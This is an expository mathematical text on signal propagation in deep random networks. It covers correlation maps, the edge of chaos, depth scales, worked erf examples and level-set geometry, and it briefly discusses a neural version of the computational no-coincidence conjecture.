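The correlation map describes how one layer changes the correlation between two inputs, and a deep network applies it repeatedly. Poole and colleagues showed that the slope of this map at $c = 1$, which they call $\chi_1$, determines what happens to two nearly identical inputs. Depth makes them more alike if $\chi_1$ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and pulls them apart if it is above 1 (the chaotic phase). To compute $\chi_1$, we first need the variance at which the pre-activations settle.

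### Iterating the variance to its fixed point

For a single input, the covariance recursion reduces to a map from the variance at one layer to the variance at the next:

$$q^{l+1} = F(q^l), \qquad F(q) = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt q\, z)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2,$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian. We apply $F$ repeatedly until the variance stops changing, at a fixed point $q^* = F(q^*)$. For tanh, $F$ is increasing and concave. With non-zero biases it has a single fixed point, which is positive and attracts every starting value, because each layer adds fresh bias and keeps the signal from dying out. Without biases, the variance shrinks to zero when $\sigma_w^2 \le 1$. Above 1, zero becomes unstable and a positive fixed point takes over.

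Poole and colleagues calculated that for tanh, the variance often comes within 1% of $q^*$ after four layers, whatever the length of the input. Two inputs of different lengths therefore soon have nearly the same variance, and from then on only their correlation matters.

For the ReLU network from the earlier examples, with $\sigma_w^2 = 1.5$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0.1$, the map is $F(q) = 0.75q + 0.1$ and the fixed point is $q^* = 0.4$. The variance falls from 1.60 in the first layer to 1.30, 1.08 and 0.91 in the next three, and each layer removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 0.4. With $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and the same $\sigma_b^2$, the variance would grow by 0.1 at every layer, without limit.

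The stability of the fixed point is worth checking. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, points out that for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the fixed points with $\chi_1 = 1$ and $q^*$ below about 3.6 are unstable. A deep GELU network started there drifts to large variances, where it behaves like a ReLU network.

### Reading the graph of the correlation map

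Once both inputs have variance $q^*$, the correlation map is the same at every layer:

$$f(c) = \frac{\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(u_1)\phi(u_2)] + \sigma_b^2}{q^*},$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are Gaussian with variance $q^*$ and correlation $c$. To see where repeated application leads, plot $f(c)$ against $c$ and add the diagonal. Where the curve lies above the diagonal, the next layer's correlation is higher, and where it lies below, the next layer's correlation is lower. The correlation stays put where the two lines meet.

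They always meet at $c = 1$. At that point $u_1 = u_2$, so the numerator is $F(q^*)$, which equals $q^*$. This must hold because a network responds identically to identical inputs. Whether the network is ordered or chaotic depends on whether two nearly identical inputs move towards $c = 1$ or away from it.

The power series from the previous section shows that the curve is convex between 0 and 1 and that $f(0)$ is never negative. If the slope at $c = 1$ is at most 1, the curve lies above the diagonal from 0 to 1, because a convex curve lies above its tangent. The correlation of every pair of inputs then tends to 1. If the slope is greater than 1, the curve is below the diagonal just to the left of $c = 1$, so nearby inputs separate. The curve is on or above the diagonal at $c = 0$, so it must meet the diagonal at some $c^*$ between 0 and 1. Convexity rules out any other meeting point below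 1, so the correlation of every pair that starts between 0 and 1 tends to $c^*$.

The Hermite expansion also gives a formula for the slope. Differentiating a normalised Hermite polynomial gives $h_n' = \sqrt n\, h_{n-1}$. From $\phi(\sqrt{q^*} z) = \sum_n a_n h_n(z)$ we therefore get $\sqrt{q^*}\,\phi'(\sqrt{q^*} z) = \sum_n \sqrt n\, a_n h_{n-1}(z)$, and

$$f'(c) = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{q^*}\sum_n n\, a_n^2\, c^{n-1} = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(u_1)\phi'(u_2)].$$

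At $c = 1$ this becomes

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\, z)^2\big].$$

Poole and colleagues also derive $\chi_1$ by following a small random perturbation of one layer's pre-activations. The activation function multiplies each component of the perturbation by a slope $\phi'$, and the random weights multiply the average squared length by $\sigma_w^2$. Each layer therefore multiplies the perturbation's squared length by $\chi_1$ and its length by $\sqrt{\chi_1}$. The logarithm of $\chi_1$ is analogous to the Lyapunov exponent, which is positive for chaotic dynamical systems. Because a feedforward network has only $L$ layers, Poole and colleagues call this behavior transient chaos.

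### The phase diagram

The points where $\chi_1 = 1$ form a boundary in the plane of $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. Researchers call this boundary the edge of chaos, as Murray, Abrol and Tanner (2021) note in *Activation function design for deep networks*.

For tanh with a bias variance of 0.09, the value Poole and colleagues use, the boundary lies at a weight variance of about 1.95, according to Caesar. Below it, the shared biases and the flattening of tanh dominate, so any two inputs converge. Above it, the weights and the nonlinearity decorrelate inputs while the biases correlate them, and the balance gives a limiting correlation $c^* < 1$. As the weight variance grows, $c^*$ falls. Poole and colleagues describe it as reaching zero for large weights, but this is an approximation, because for tanh $f(0) = \sigma_b^2/q^*$, which is positive whenever there are biases.

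*On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) plots the outputs of random networks with 20 layers of 300 neurons for inputs across a square. In the ordered phase, the plots are nearly flat for both tanh and ReLU. In the chaotic phase, the tanh output jumps between neighbouring inputs, and in the limit of infinite width and depth it would be discontinuous everywhere.

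ReLU networks don't divide neatly into ordered and chaotic. With biases, the variance converges with depth only if $\sigma_w^2 < 2$, where $\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2/2$ is below 1. At $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ the variance stays bounded only without biases, so Hayou and colleagues reduce the boundary to the single point $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, $\sigma_b^2 = 0$. Above 2, small distances between representations grow with depth, but the lengths of the representations grow just as fast. Without biases, the ReLU correlation map is the same for every weight variance and correlations always rise towards 1, so the angle between nearby inputs doesn't grow even when the outputs explode.

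### How many layers it takes

Schoenholz and colleagues studied how quickly the variance and the correlation approach their limits. Near a fixed point, a smooth map is almost a straight line, so each layer multiplies the remaining deviation by roughly the slope at that point. After $l$ layers, the deviation is roughly proportional to $\text{slope}^l = e^{-l/\xi}$, where $\xi = -1/\ln(\text{slope})$. The depth scale $\xi$ is the number of layers over which the deviation falls by a factor of $e$.

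For the variance we need the slope of $F$. Differentiating under the average gives $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[z\,\phi\,\phi']/\sqrt{q^*}$, with $\phi$ and its derivative evaluated at $\sqrt{q^*}z$. Gaussian integration by parts, $\mathbb{E}[z\,g(z)] = \mathbb{E}[g'(z)]$, turns this into

$$F'(q^*) = \chi_1 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\,\phi''], \qquad \xi_q = -\frac{1}{\ln F'(q^*)}.$$

For the correlation, the slope of $f$ at its stable fixed point gives

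$$\xi_c = -\frac{1}{\ln f'(c^*)}.$$

In the ordered phase $c^* = 1$, so $\xi_c = -1/\ln\chi_1$. The last line for this case in the appendix of Schoenholz and colleagues has a stray minus sign, which would make the decorrelation change sign at every layer.

As $\chi_1$ approaches 1 from below, its logarithm goes to zero and $\xi_c$ diverges. The same happens from above. With biases, $c^*$ approaches 1 as we near the boundary, and a second-order expansion shows what happens to the slope there. Writing $\varepsilon = 1 - c$ for the decorrelation, we have

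$$\varepsilon' \approx \chi_1\varepsilon - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{2}{f''(1)}.$$

The chaotic fixed point is at $\varepsilon = \beta(\chi_1 - 1)$, where the slope is $2 - \chi_1$. So the depth scale $\xi_c$ is about $1/|\chi_1 - 1|$ on either side of $\chi_1 = 1$, and $\chi_1 = 0.99$ and $\chi_1 = 1.01$ both give about 100 layers.

For tanh, $\phi''$ always has the opposite sign to $\phi$, because the curve flattens on both sides of zero. This makes $\mathbb{E}[\phi\,\phi'']$ negative, so $F'(q^*)$ is still below 1 when $\chi_1$ reaches 1, and the variance does not slow down too. Caesar's expansion for small $q^*$ gives $1 - F'(q^*) \approx 2q^*$ on the boundary, so $\xi_q \approx 1/(2q^*)$. This depth scale is finite everywhere on the boundary except at the end without biases, where $q^* = 0$. For ReLU, $\mathbb{E}[\phi\,\phi'']$ is zero, and the two depth scales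 diverge together.

Schoenholz and colleagues tested the formulas at weight variances from 0.1 to 3.0 and bias variances from 0.01 to 0.3. They started each pair of inputs at variance 0.8 and correlation 0.6, iterated the recursions, and fitted exponentials to the deviations. The fitted depth scales agreed well with the predicted ones, which confirms the expansion around the fixed points. The recursions themselves assume infinite width, and the simulations by Poole and colleagues, described earlier, support that assumption. In those simulations, the correlation typically takes about 20 layers to approach its limit.

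### A worked example with erf

For erf every quantity has a closed form. Setting $x' = x$ in the arcsine kernel gives the variance map without biases,

$$F(q) = \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{2q}{1+2q}.$$

For small $q$ this is about $(4\sigma_w^2/\pi)\,q$. If $\sigma_w^2$ is below $\pi/4 \approx 0.785$, every layer shrinks the variance, and $q^* = 0$. Above $\pi/4$, a positive fixed point appears. The derivative of erf is $(2/\sqrt\pi)\,e^{-z^2}$, and averaging its square gives

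$$\chi_1 = \frac{4\sigma_w^2}{\pi\sqrt{1+4q^*}}.$$

This equals 1 at $\sigma_w^2 = \pi/4$ and $q^* = 0$, so the boundary without biases is at $\sigma_w^2 = \pi/4$. The erf boundary is lower than the tanh boundary, which is at 1, because erf is steeper at zero.

With $\sigma_w^2 = 4$, applying $F$ a few times from $q = 1$ gives $q^* \approx 2.51$. Then $\chi_1 = 16/(\pi\sqrt{11.05}) \approx 1.53$, so the network is chaotic. The correlation map is $f(c) = \arcsin(0.834\,c)/\arcsin(0.834)$, which passes through zero, so $c^* = 0$. Its slope there is 0.846, which gives $\xi_c \approx 6.0$. Two inputs with correlation 0.9 have correlation 0.62 after five more layers, 0.31 after ten and 0.06 after twenty.

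| $\sigma_w^2$ | $q^*$ | $\chi_1$ | $\xi_q$ (layers) | $\xi_c$ (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 120 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 1.2 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 2.51 | 1.53 | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 7.78 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 3.8 |

The limiting correlation is zero in every row, but a network with $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ would need hundreds of layers to reach it. A 20-layer network with this variance is formally chaotic, but in practice it nearly preserves correlations. The phase alone therefore doesn't determine how a network of a given depth behaves.

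Even small biases change the limiting correlation $c^*$. With $\sigma_w^2 = 4$, a bias variance of 0.1 raises $c^*$ from 0 to 0.20, while the fixed point moves only to $q^* = 2.64$ and $\chi_1$ only to 1.50.

Without biases, a network with $\sigma_w^2$ below $\pi/4$ is ordered only in the sense that distances between inputs shrink. The representations of all inputs shrink towards zero, and the squared distance between any two is multiplied by about $4\sigma_w^2/\pi$ at each layer. Because erf is almost linear near zero and linear functions preserve correlations, the correlation between two inputs settles at a value that depends on the pair. Inputs converge in angle only if biases keep $q^*$ positive.

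To trace the whole boundary with biases, it is easiest to choose $q^*$ first, as Caesar does. The condition $\chi_1 = 1$ gives the weight variance, and the fixed-point equation then gives the bias variance. For erf,

$$\sigma_w^2 = \frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{1+4q^*}, \qquad \sigma_b^2 = q^* - \frac{\sqrt{1+4q^*}}{2}\arcsin\frac{2q^*}{1+2q^*}.$$

On this line $F'(q^*) = 1/(1+2q^*)$, so $\xi_q = 1/\ln(1+2q^*)$.

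| $q^*$ | $\sigma_w^2$ at the boundary | $\sigma_b^2$ at the boundary | $\xi_q$ (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.785 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.010 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 0.047 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.76 | 0.184 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.36 | 0.609 | 0.6 |

Some activation functions have no such line. According to Caesar, the calculation always gives a negative bias variance for the sigmoid and softplus, which are nonzero at zero.

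### What happens exactly at the boundary

In a critical network, correlations still converge to 1 even though $\xi_c$ is infinite, because the correlation curve lies above the diagonal. The infinite $\xi_c$ means only that the convergence is slower than exponential.

For smooth activation functions, the second-order expansion gives the rate at which the correlation $c$ approaches 1 when $\chi_1 = 1$. Each layer reduces the decorrelation $\varepsilon = 1 - c$ to about $\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2/\beta$, so $1/\varepsilon$ grows by about $1/\beta$ per layer. After a large number of layers $L$, $1 - c \approx \beta/L$, a rate that Hayou and colleagues prove for a class of activation functions that includes tanh. For erf, $\beta = (1+4q^*)/(2q^{*2})$. At $q^* = 1$, $\beta$ is 2.5 and $1-c$ is about 0.025 after 100 layers. When $q^*$ is smaller, the network is closer to linear, so $\beta$ is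 larger and convergence is slower.

Critical ReLU loses the distinction faster. Differentiating the ReLU map gives $f'(c) = 1 - \arccos(c)/\pi$. Near $c = 1$ the arccosine behaves like $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, a consequence of the kink in ReLU at zero. Integrating, Hayou and colleagues find

$$\varepsilon' \approx \varepsilon - s\,\varepsilon^{3/2}, \qquad s = \frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi} \approx 0.300.$$

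For small $\varepsilon$, the reduction $s\,\varepsilon^{3/2}$ is much larger than $\varepsilon^2/\beta$. Under this rule $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$ grows by about $s/2$ per layer, so after many layers $\varepsilon^{-1/2} \approx sL/2$ and

$$1 - c \approx \frac{4}{s^2L^2} = \frac{9\pi^2}{2L^2}.$$

The formula is accurate only for deep networks. Two inputs with uncorrelated first-layer pre-activations have $1-c \approx 0.13$ after ten more layers, while the formula gives 0.44. After 100 layers the values are 0.0036 and 0.0044, and after 1,000 they differ by 3%. By then the starting correlation has almost no effect on $1-c$.

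Hayou and colleagues conclude from this comparison that smooth activation functions carry information about inputs deeper than ReLU does. But even ReLU's rate in this comparison is slow relative to the ordered phase. In that phase, with $\chi_1 = 0.75$ as in the ReLU example with biases, 100 layers multiply a small decorrelation by about $3\times10^{-13}$.

### When all inputs become uncorrelated

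In the erf example without biases, distinct inputs end up uncorrelated, while in critical ReLU networks they end up identical. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) gives a simple criterion for when the limiting correlation is zero.

They fix the variance at 1 instead of letting it settle. All inputs have the same length, chosen to make the first-layer variance 1, there are no biases, and every later layer has

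$$\sigma_w^2 = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]}.$$

For ReLU this is the familiar value 2. The theorem concerns inputs no two of which are multiples of each other. Their correlations decay to zero exponentially with depth if and only if $\phi$ is nonlinear and has zero Gaussian mean,

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)] = 0.$$

If the mean is not zero, the correlations have a positive limit.

The proof uses the graph of the correlation map $f$. Without biases, $f(0) = \mathbb{E}[\phi(z)]^2/\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]$. If the mean $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)]$ is non-zero, then $f(0) > 0$, so zero isn't a fixed point and can't be the limit. If the mean is zero, the curve passes through both $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. When $\phi$ is nonlinear, the curve is strictly convex between these points and lies below the diagonal, so every layer reduces a correlation between 0 and 1. The decay is exponential because the slope at zero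 is less than 1. Negative correlations also decay to zero, because the power series of $f$ has non-negative coefficients and so $|f(-c)| \le f(c)$ for $c \ge 0$.

A linear activation function also has zero mean, but its correlation map lies exactly on the diagonal, so correlations never change. The two inputs must not be multiples of each other, because with an odd activation function such as tanh, $x$ and $-x$ give exactly opposite outputs at every depth.

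Subtracting a constant from the activation function can change a network from critical to chaotic. Subtracting the mean of 0.399 from ReLU's output removes the component that all representations share. The norm-preserving weight variance then rises from 2 to 2.93, and the slope of the correlation map at $c = 1$ rises from 1 to 1.47. The slope at $c = 0$ is 0.73. After ten layers, two inputs with an initial correlation of 0.9 reach 0.956 with ordinary critical ReLU, but 0.30 with the shifted version.

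### Random networks as test objects

Dunbar and Aaronson wanted this result for a question about interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a computational no-coincidence conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a random circuit has an extremely unlikely property, there should be a short explanation of why. The original version concerns random reversible circuits that map $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits, and the unlikely property is that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a fast verifier that accepts every circuit with this property when given a suitable short explanation, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever explanation it is given. If the conjecture is true, that is evidence that rare behaviour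 leaves a detectable structure, but if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, including inside AI models.

Such a test needs random objects whose outputs are nearly independent, since otherwise one can't tell how surprising a property is. Reversible circuits provably meet this requirement. Dunbar and Aaronson propose instead using networks with zero-mean activation functions, which are closer to the systems people want to understand. Ordinary ReLU networks would not work, because their outputs for different inputs are strongly correlated.

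Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the conjecture uses tanh networks with $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs, width $n$ and a depth proportional to $\log n$. The property is that none of the $2^n$ inputs with components $\pm1$ gives an output whose components are all negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture holds.

As stated, however, the property does not look rare enough. Each output is all negative with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of inputs with all-negative outputs is exactly 1. If the outputs were independent apart from the mirror symmetry of tanh, about 37% of networks would have no such inputs, and no verifier could accept all of those networks while rejecting 99% of networks overall. In the circuit version, the expected number of coincidences is about $2^n$, and the probability of having none is about $e^{-2^n}$. Requiring only half of the output components to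 be negative would make the neural property similarly rare.

The depth is logarithmic in the width because the theorem's correlations vanish exponentially with depth, while a finite network also departs from the Gaussian limit by terms of order $1/n$. For these terms to be as small as the correlations, the width must grow exponentially with depth for most activation functions. With the shifted ReLU, correlations shrink by a factor of about 0.73 per layer once they are small, which compounds to about $10^{-4}$ over 30 layers and $10^{-8}$ over 60. The width would therefore have to be at least of order $10^4$ for 30 layers and $10^8$ for 60, even if the finite-width terms did not grow with depth.

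Dunbar and Aaronson also rely on an expansion in $1/n$ from Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin, and assume that its higher-order terms stay small. They therefore show only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small in a network of polynomial size, whereas it is exponentially small for random reversible circuits.

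## Predicting how a small input change alters the representation

Each layer multiplies a small decorrelation by $\chi_1$, so we can predict how far apart a deep network places two nearly identical inputs. Take two inputs of equal length at a small angle $\theta$, in a network without biases whose variance has settled at $q^*$. Their decorrelation starts at about $\theta^2/2$, and as long as it stays small, after $L$ further layers

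$$1 - c_L \approx \chi_1^L\,\frac{\theta^2}{2}.$$

The angle grows by a factor of $\sqrt{\chi_1}$ per layer. This prediction assumes that the direction of the input change is independent of the weights. Someone who knows the weights can choose a more damaging direction.

### The correlation spike

The erf network with $\sigma_w^2 = 4$ and no biases has $\chi_1 \approx 1.53$. Suppose two inputs start with a decorrelation of $1 - c = 10^{-4}$, which is an angle of 0.014 radians. To reach 0.1, the decorrelation must grow a thousandfold, which should take $\ln 1000/\ln 1.53 \approx 16$ layers. The exact correlation map gives 0.078 after 16 layers and 0.110 after 17. The growth slows as the inputs move apart because the map is convex. The number of layers depends only logarithmically on the starting value, so starting from $10^{-8}$ takes 22 more layers.

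The correlation plotted against the angle between inputs is a broad cosine at the first layer. With depth, the curve narrows to a spike around zero. The table shows this for the same erf network.

| Layers after the first | Correlation at 0.01 rad | Correlation at 0.1 rad | Correlation at 1 rad | Angle where the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
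| 10 | 0.996 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.030 |
| 30 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.0035 |

The width of the spike is the angle at which $\chi_1^L\theta^2/2$ is no longer small, so it is of order $\chi_1^{-L/2}$. In this network, the angle in the last column approaches $2.1\,\chi_1^{-L/2}$. With biases, the spike would have a similar shape, but the correlation would fall to its limiting value $c^*$ instead of to zero.

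Changing every pixel of the 784-pixel image from the first section by 1% gives an image at an angle of 0.01 radians from the original. After 20 further layers, the two representations have correlation 0.83, and the distance between them has grown from 1% to 58% of their length. After about 25 layers, the correlation falls to 0.5.

### Fast variation is not roughness

A deep chaotic network with a smooth activation function computes a smooth function. At every finite depth the top of the spike is a parabola, like the top of the squared exponential kernel with length-scale $\chi_1^{-L/2}$, so the random function has a slope everywhere. If we scale an output to variance 1, the slope has standard deviation $\chi_1^{L/2}$ per radian, which is 71 after 20 layers. Over distances much shorter than the length-scale the function is nearly straight, so moving the input by 0.001 radians typically changes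 the output by 7% of its standard deviation, and moving it by 0.0001 radians changes it by 0.7%.

On a larger scale it varies quickly. The formula from the first section gives an average of 71 upward zero crossings around a full circle of inputs, compared with one at the first layer.

Poole and colleagues followed such a circle of inputs through the layers and calculated the length and curvature of the resulting curve. The curvature $k$ at a point is one over the radius of the circle that fits the curve best there, so a tight bend has a high curvature. They divide all lengths by $\sqrt N$ to remove the dependence on width. Each layer then multiplies the length of the curve by $\sqrt{\chi_1}$ and changes the curvature according to

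$$k_l^2 = \frac{3\chi_2}{\chi_1^2} + \frac{k_{l-1}^2}{\chi_1}, \qquad \chi_2 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi''(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big].$$

The last term is the effect of stretching, which reduces curvature just as enlarging a circle does. The term with $\chi_2$ is new bending from the curvature of the activation function. In the chaotic phase the two effects balance, and the curvature settles at $k^2 = 3\chi_2/(\chi_1(\chi_1 - 1))$.

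For the erf network, $\chi_2 \approx 1.39$. The curve's radius of curvature falls from 1.58 to 0.44 and stays there, while its length grows from 10 to 711 over 20 layers. All the representations have the same norm, so the curve lies on a sphere and has to fold back and forth as it grows. After 20 layers, its direction has turned through about 256 full circles, compared with one for the original circle.

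Poole and colleagues checked these formulas on tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, and the measured lengths and curvatures agreed with the theory. The correlation between points on the circle also narrowed with depth, as predicted. When they projected the curves to two or three dimensions, the bends seemed to get tighter with every layer. They explain that this is an artefact of the projection, because the true radius of curvature stays constant.

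They also prove that width is a poor substitute for depth. With one hidden layer of $N$ tanh or erf neurons, the image of the circle has a length of at most $4\sqrt N$ in the same units, whatever the weights. (The paper states $2\sqrt N$, but its theorem gives $4\sqrt N$.) After 20 layers of the erf network, the curve still has length 440 once the activation function is applied. A single hidden layer would need more than 12,000 neurons to match that, and each extra layer of the deep network multiplies the required width by 1.53.

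A similar folding appears in the decision boundaries of classifiers. A linear classifier on the last layer has a flat boundary in that layer. Poole and colleagues traced the boundary back to the input layer numerically and found that some of its curvatures grow exponentially with the number of layers.

### A step-like activation function

Now replace erf with the sign function, which returns 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The calculation behind the arcsine kernel gives its correlation map directly. If the pre-activations have correlation $c = \cos\theta$, then

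$$c' = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin c = 1 - \frac{2\theta}{\pi}.$$

Two inputs 0.01 radians apart have correlation 0.994 after one such layer, 0.928 after two and 0.757 after three. In the erf network, the correlation after three layers is still 0.9998.

The sign map has an infinite slope at $c = 1$, so there is no finite $\chi_1$ and small differences do not grow exponentially. Instead, each layer turns a small decorrelation $\varepsilon$ into about $0.90\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is much larger than $\varepsilon$. The relative increase is greater for smaller $\varepsilon$.

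Making the input change ten times smaller, 0.001 radians, therefore raises the correlation after three layers only from 0.757 to 0.864. For a correlation of 0.99, the inputs would have to be within $3 \times 10^{-8}$ radians of each other, compared with 0.075 radians in the erf network. After one sign layer, the kernel has a sharp peak at zero distance, like the exponential kernel from the first section, and the random function is continuous but not differentiable anywhere, and further layers make it rougher.

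This roughness at all scales exists only at infinite width. In a finite network, an input change of angle $\theta$ flips each first-layer neuron with probability $\theta/\pi$. With 1,000 neurons, a change of 0.01 radians flips about three, while a change of 0.001 radians flips none in about 73% of draws, so the later layers don't change either.

### The size and dimension of level sets

A level set is the set of inputs at which the output has a given value, such as the boundary between positive and negative outputs. In *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025) calculate how large these sets are for infinitely wide networks whose weight variance is chosen so that every layer has variance 1. The inputs lie on a sphere of dimension $d$. For the ordinary sphere in three-dimensional space, $d = 2$ and the level sets are normally curves.

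Their results depend on how the correlation map $f$ behaves just below 1. They write

$$f(1-t) = p(t) + a\,t^\beta + \text{smaller terms},$$

where $p$ is a polynomial of degree less than $\beta$, and require a similar expansion near −1. The index $\beta$, which has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in the previous section, is the largest such exponent up to 2. It measures how smooth the kernel is at zero distance. For the sign function $\beta = 1/2$, for ReLU $\beta = 3/2$, and for smooth functions such as tanh and erf $\beta = 2$.

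If $\beta$ is greater than 1, the random function has a continuous slope, and the expected size of the level set at height $u$ is

$$\omega_{d-1}\,\chi_1^{L/2}\,e^{-u^2/2}.$$

Here $\omega_{d-1}$ is the size of a sphere of dimension $d-1$, which for $d = 2$ is the length of the equator. At $u = 0$, a linear function without biases is zero on an equator, and each random layer multiplies the expected length of the zero set by $\sqrt{\chi_1}$. After 20 layers of the erf network, the boundary between positive and negative outputs is on average 71 times as long as the equator. In the ordered phase the expected length shrinks towards zero with depth, and at $\chi_1 = 1$ it does not change.

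If $\beta$ is less than 1, the expected size is infinite and the level sets are fractals. The Hausdorff dimension $D$ of a set describes how many small balls it takes to cover it, which for sets like these is roughly $r^{-D}$ balls of radius $r$. For a smooth curve $D = 1$, and for a surface $D = 2$. Di Lillo and colleagues prove that, with positive probability, the level set of the random network has dimension

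$$d - \beta^L.$$

The power $\beta^L$ comes from composing the map with itself. One layer turns a decorrelation $t$ into a multiple of $t^\beta$, two layers turn it into a multiple of $(t^\beta)^\beta = t^{\beta^2}$, and so on. For the sign function on the ordinary sphere, the boundary has dimension 1.5 after one layer, 1.75 after two and 1.875 after three. As depth increases, the dimension approaches 2, so the boundary almost fills the sphere.

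The dimension depends only on behaviour at tiny distances. The Heaviside function, which returns 0 or 1 instead of −1 or 1, also has $\beta = 1/2$ and gives the same dimensions. But its outputs have a positive mean, so correlations between distinct inputs settle at 0.79 rather than zero.

Di Lillo and colleagues simulated random functions on the ordinary sphere to check both cases. As they refined the pixel grid, the measured boundary length kept growing with Heaviside activations but not with ReLU. The growth with Heaviside activations was faster in deeper networks. To test the growth rate for smooth activations, they used $\phi(x) = e^{-ax^2/2}$, for which $\chi_1 = a^2/(2a+1)$. The boundary length shrank with depth at $a = 1$, stayed constant at $a = 1 + \sqrt2$ and grew exponentially at $a = 9$.

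For $a = 9$ they report close agreement with the formula up to about 40 layers. Beyond that the measured lengths are too small, which they attribute to leaving out frequencies above 1,536. But with $a = 9$ the formula gives $\chi_1 = 81/19 \approx 4.3$, so typical frequencies would pass 1,536 after about ten layers rather than 40. Either the parameter or the depth must differ from what the paper states, so this test supports exponential growth but not the precise rate.

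### The frequencies behind the spike

The same results can be explained in terms of frequencies. We can write a random function on the sphere as a sum of spherical harmonics, just as we can write a periodic signal as a sum of sines and cosines. Spherical harmonics are wave patterns with frequencies $\ell = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, where the pattern at $\ell = 0$ is constant and those at higher $\ell$ oscillate faster. The angular power spectrum gives the variance of each pattern's coefficient. In *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2024) add up the variance at each frequency. When the total variance is 1, these sums form a probability distribution over frequencies, and they track how its moments change through the layers.

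The shares are also the coefficients when we write the kernel as a sum of Gegenbauer polynomials, one for each frequency. The polynomial for frequency $\ell$ has slope $\ell(\ell+d-1)/d$ at $c = 1$, and the slope of the whole kernel there is $\chi_1^L$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\ell+d-1)\big] = d\,\chi_1^L,$$

where the average weights each frequency by its share of the variance. On a circle ($d = 1$) this is simply $\mathbb{E}[\ell^2] = \chi_1^L$, so after 20 layers of the erf network the root-mean-square frequency is 71. A narrow spike and a high typical frequency are two descriptions of the same thing.

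The rougher the function, the more slowly its spectrum falls off at high frequencies. The 2025 paper shows that, for $\beta < 1$, a share of variance falling as $\ell^{-(2\beta+1)}$ corresponds to a kernel with index $\beta$. For one sign layer, the share falls as $\ell^{-2}$, which is too slow for $\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]$ to be finite, so the function has no slope. After three sign layers, the index is 1/8 and the share falls only as $\ell^{-1.25}$. The variance above a given frequency then falls as $\ell^{-1/4}$, so capturing 90% of the remaining variance requires including frequencies up to 10,000 times higher. In the erf network, the shares fall off rapidly at any depth once $\ell$ is well above the typical frequency.

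### The shape of the kernel at great depth

Inputs further apart than the spike's width, $\chi_1^{-L/2}$, may not yet have reached the limiting correlation $c^*$. In the table for the erf network, the spike is 0.03 radians wide after 20 layers, but inputs 0.1 radians apart still have correlation 0.21.

We can work out this tail with a short argument. Two inputs at a small angle $\theta$ need about $2\ln(1/\theta)/\ln\chi_1$ layers to separate. In the remaining layers, their correlation approaches $c^*$ by a factor of $f'(c^*)$ per layer. Outside the spike, the difference from $c^*$ is therefore proportional to

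$$f'(c^*)^L\,\theta^{-2\nu}, \qquad \nu = -\frac{\ln f'(c^*)}{\ln\chi_1}.$$

*Phase Transitions in the Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Maini and Marinucci, 2026) proves that the kernel, after subtracting $c^*$ and dividing by $f'(c^*)^L$, converges to a fixed curve as the depth $L$ grows. This curve has a power-law singularity of order $2\nu$ at zero distance. For the erf network, $f'(c^*) = 0.846$ and $2\nu \approx 0.79$, so halving a small angle should multiply the correlation by 1.7. The exact correlation after 20 layers rises from 0.12 to 0.21 when the angle falls from 0.2 to 0.1 radians, which is consistent with this prediction.

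The tail affects how averages over many inputs vary from one random network to another. Consider the fraction of the sphere on which the output exceeds some non-zero threshold, after removing the output's average over the sphere and rescaling to variance 1. If distant regions were nearly independent, this fraction would be like an average over many independent trials, and its fluctuations would be Gaussian. Di Lillo and colleagues prove that as depth grows this happens only if

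$$Q \ge \frac{d}{2\nu},$$

where $Q$, the Hermite rank, is the degree of the lowest Hermite polynomial that contributes to the quantity in question. It is always at least 2, and it equals 2 for this fraction. When $Q$ is smaller than $d/(2\nu)$, the fluctuations have a non-Gaussian limit.

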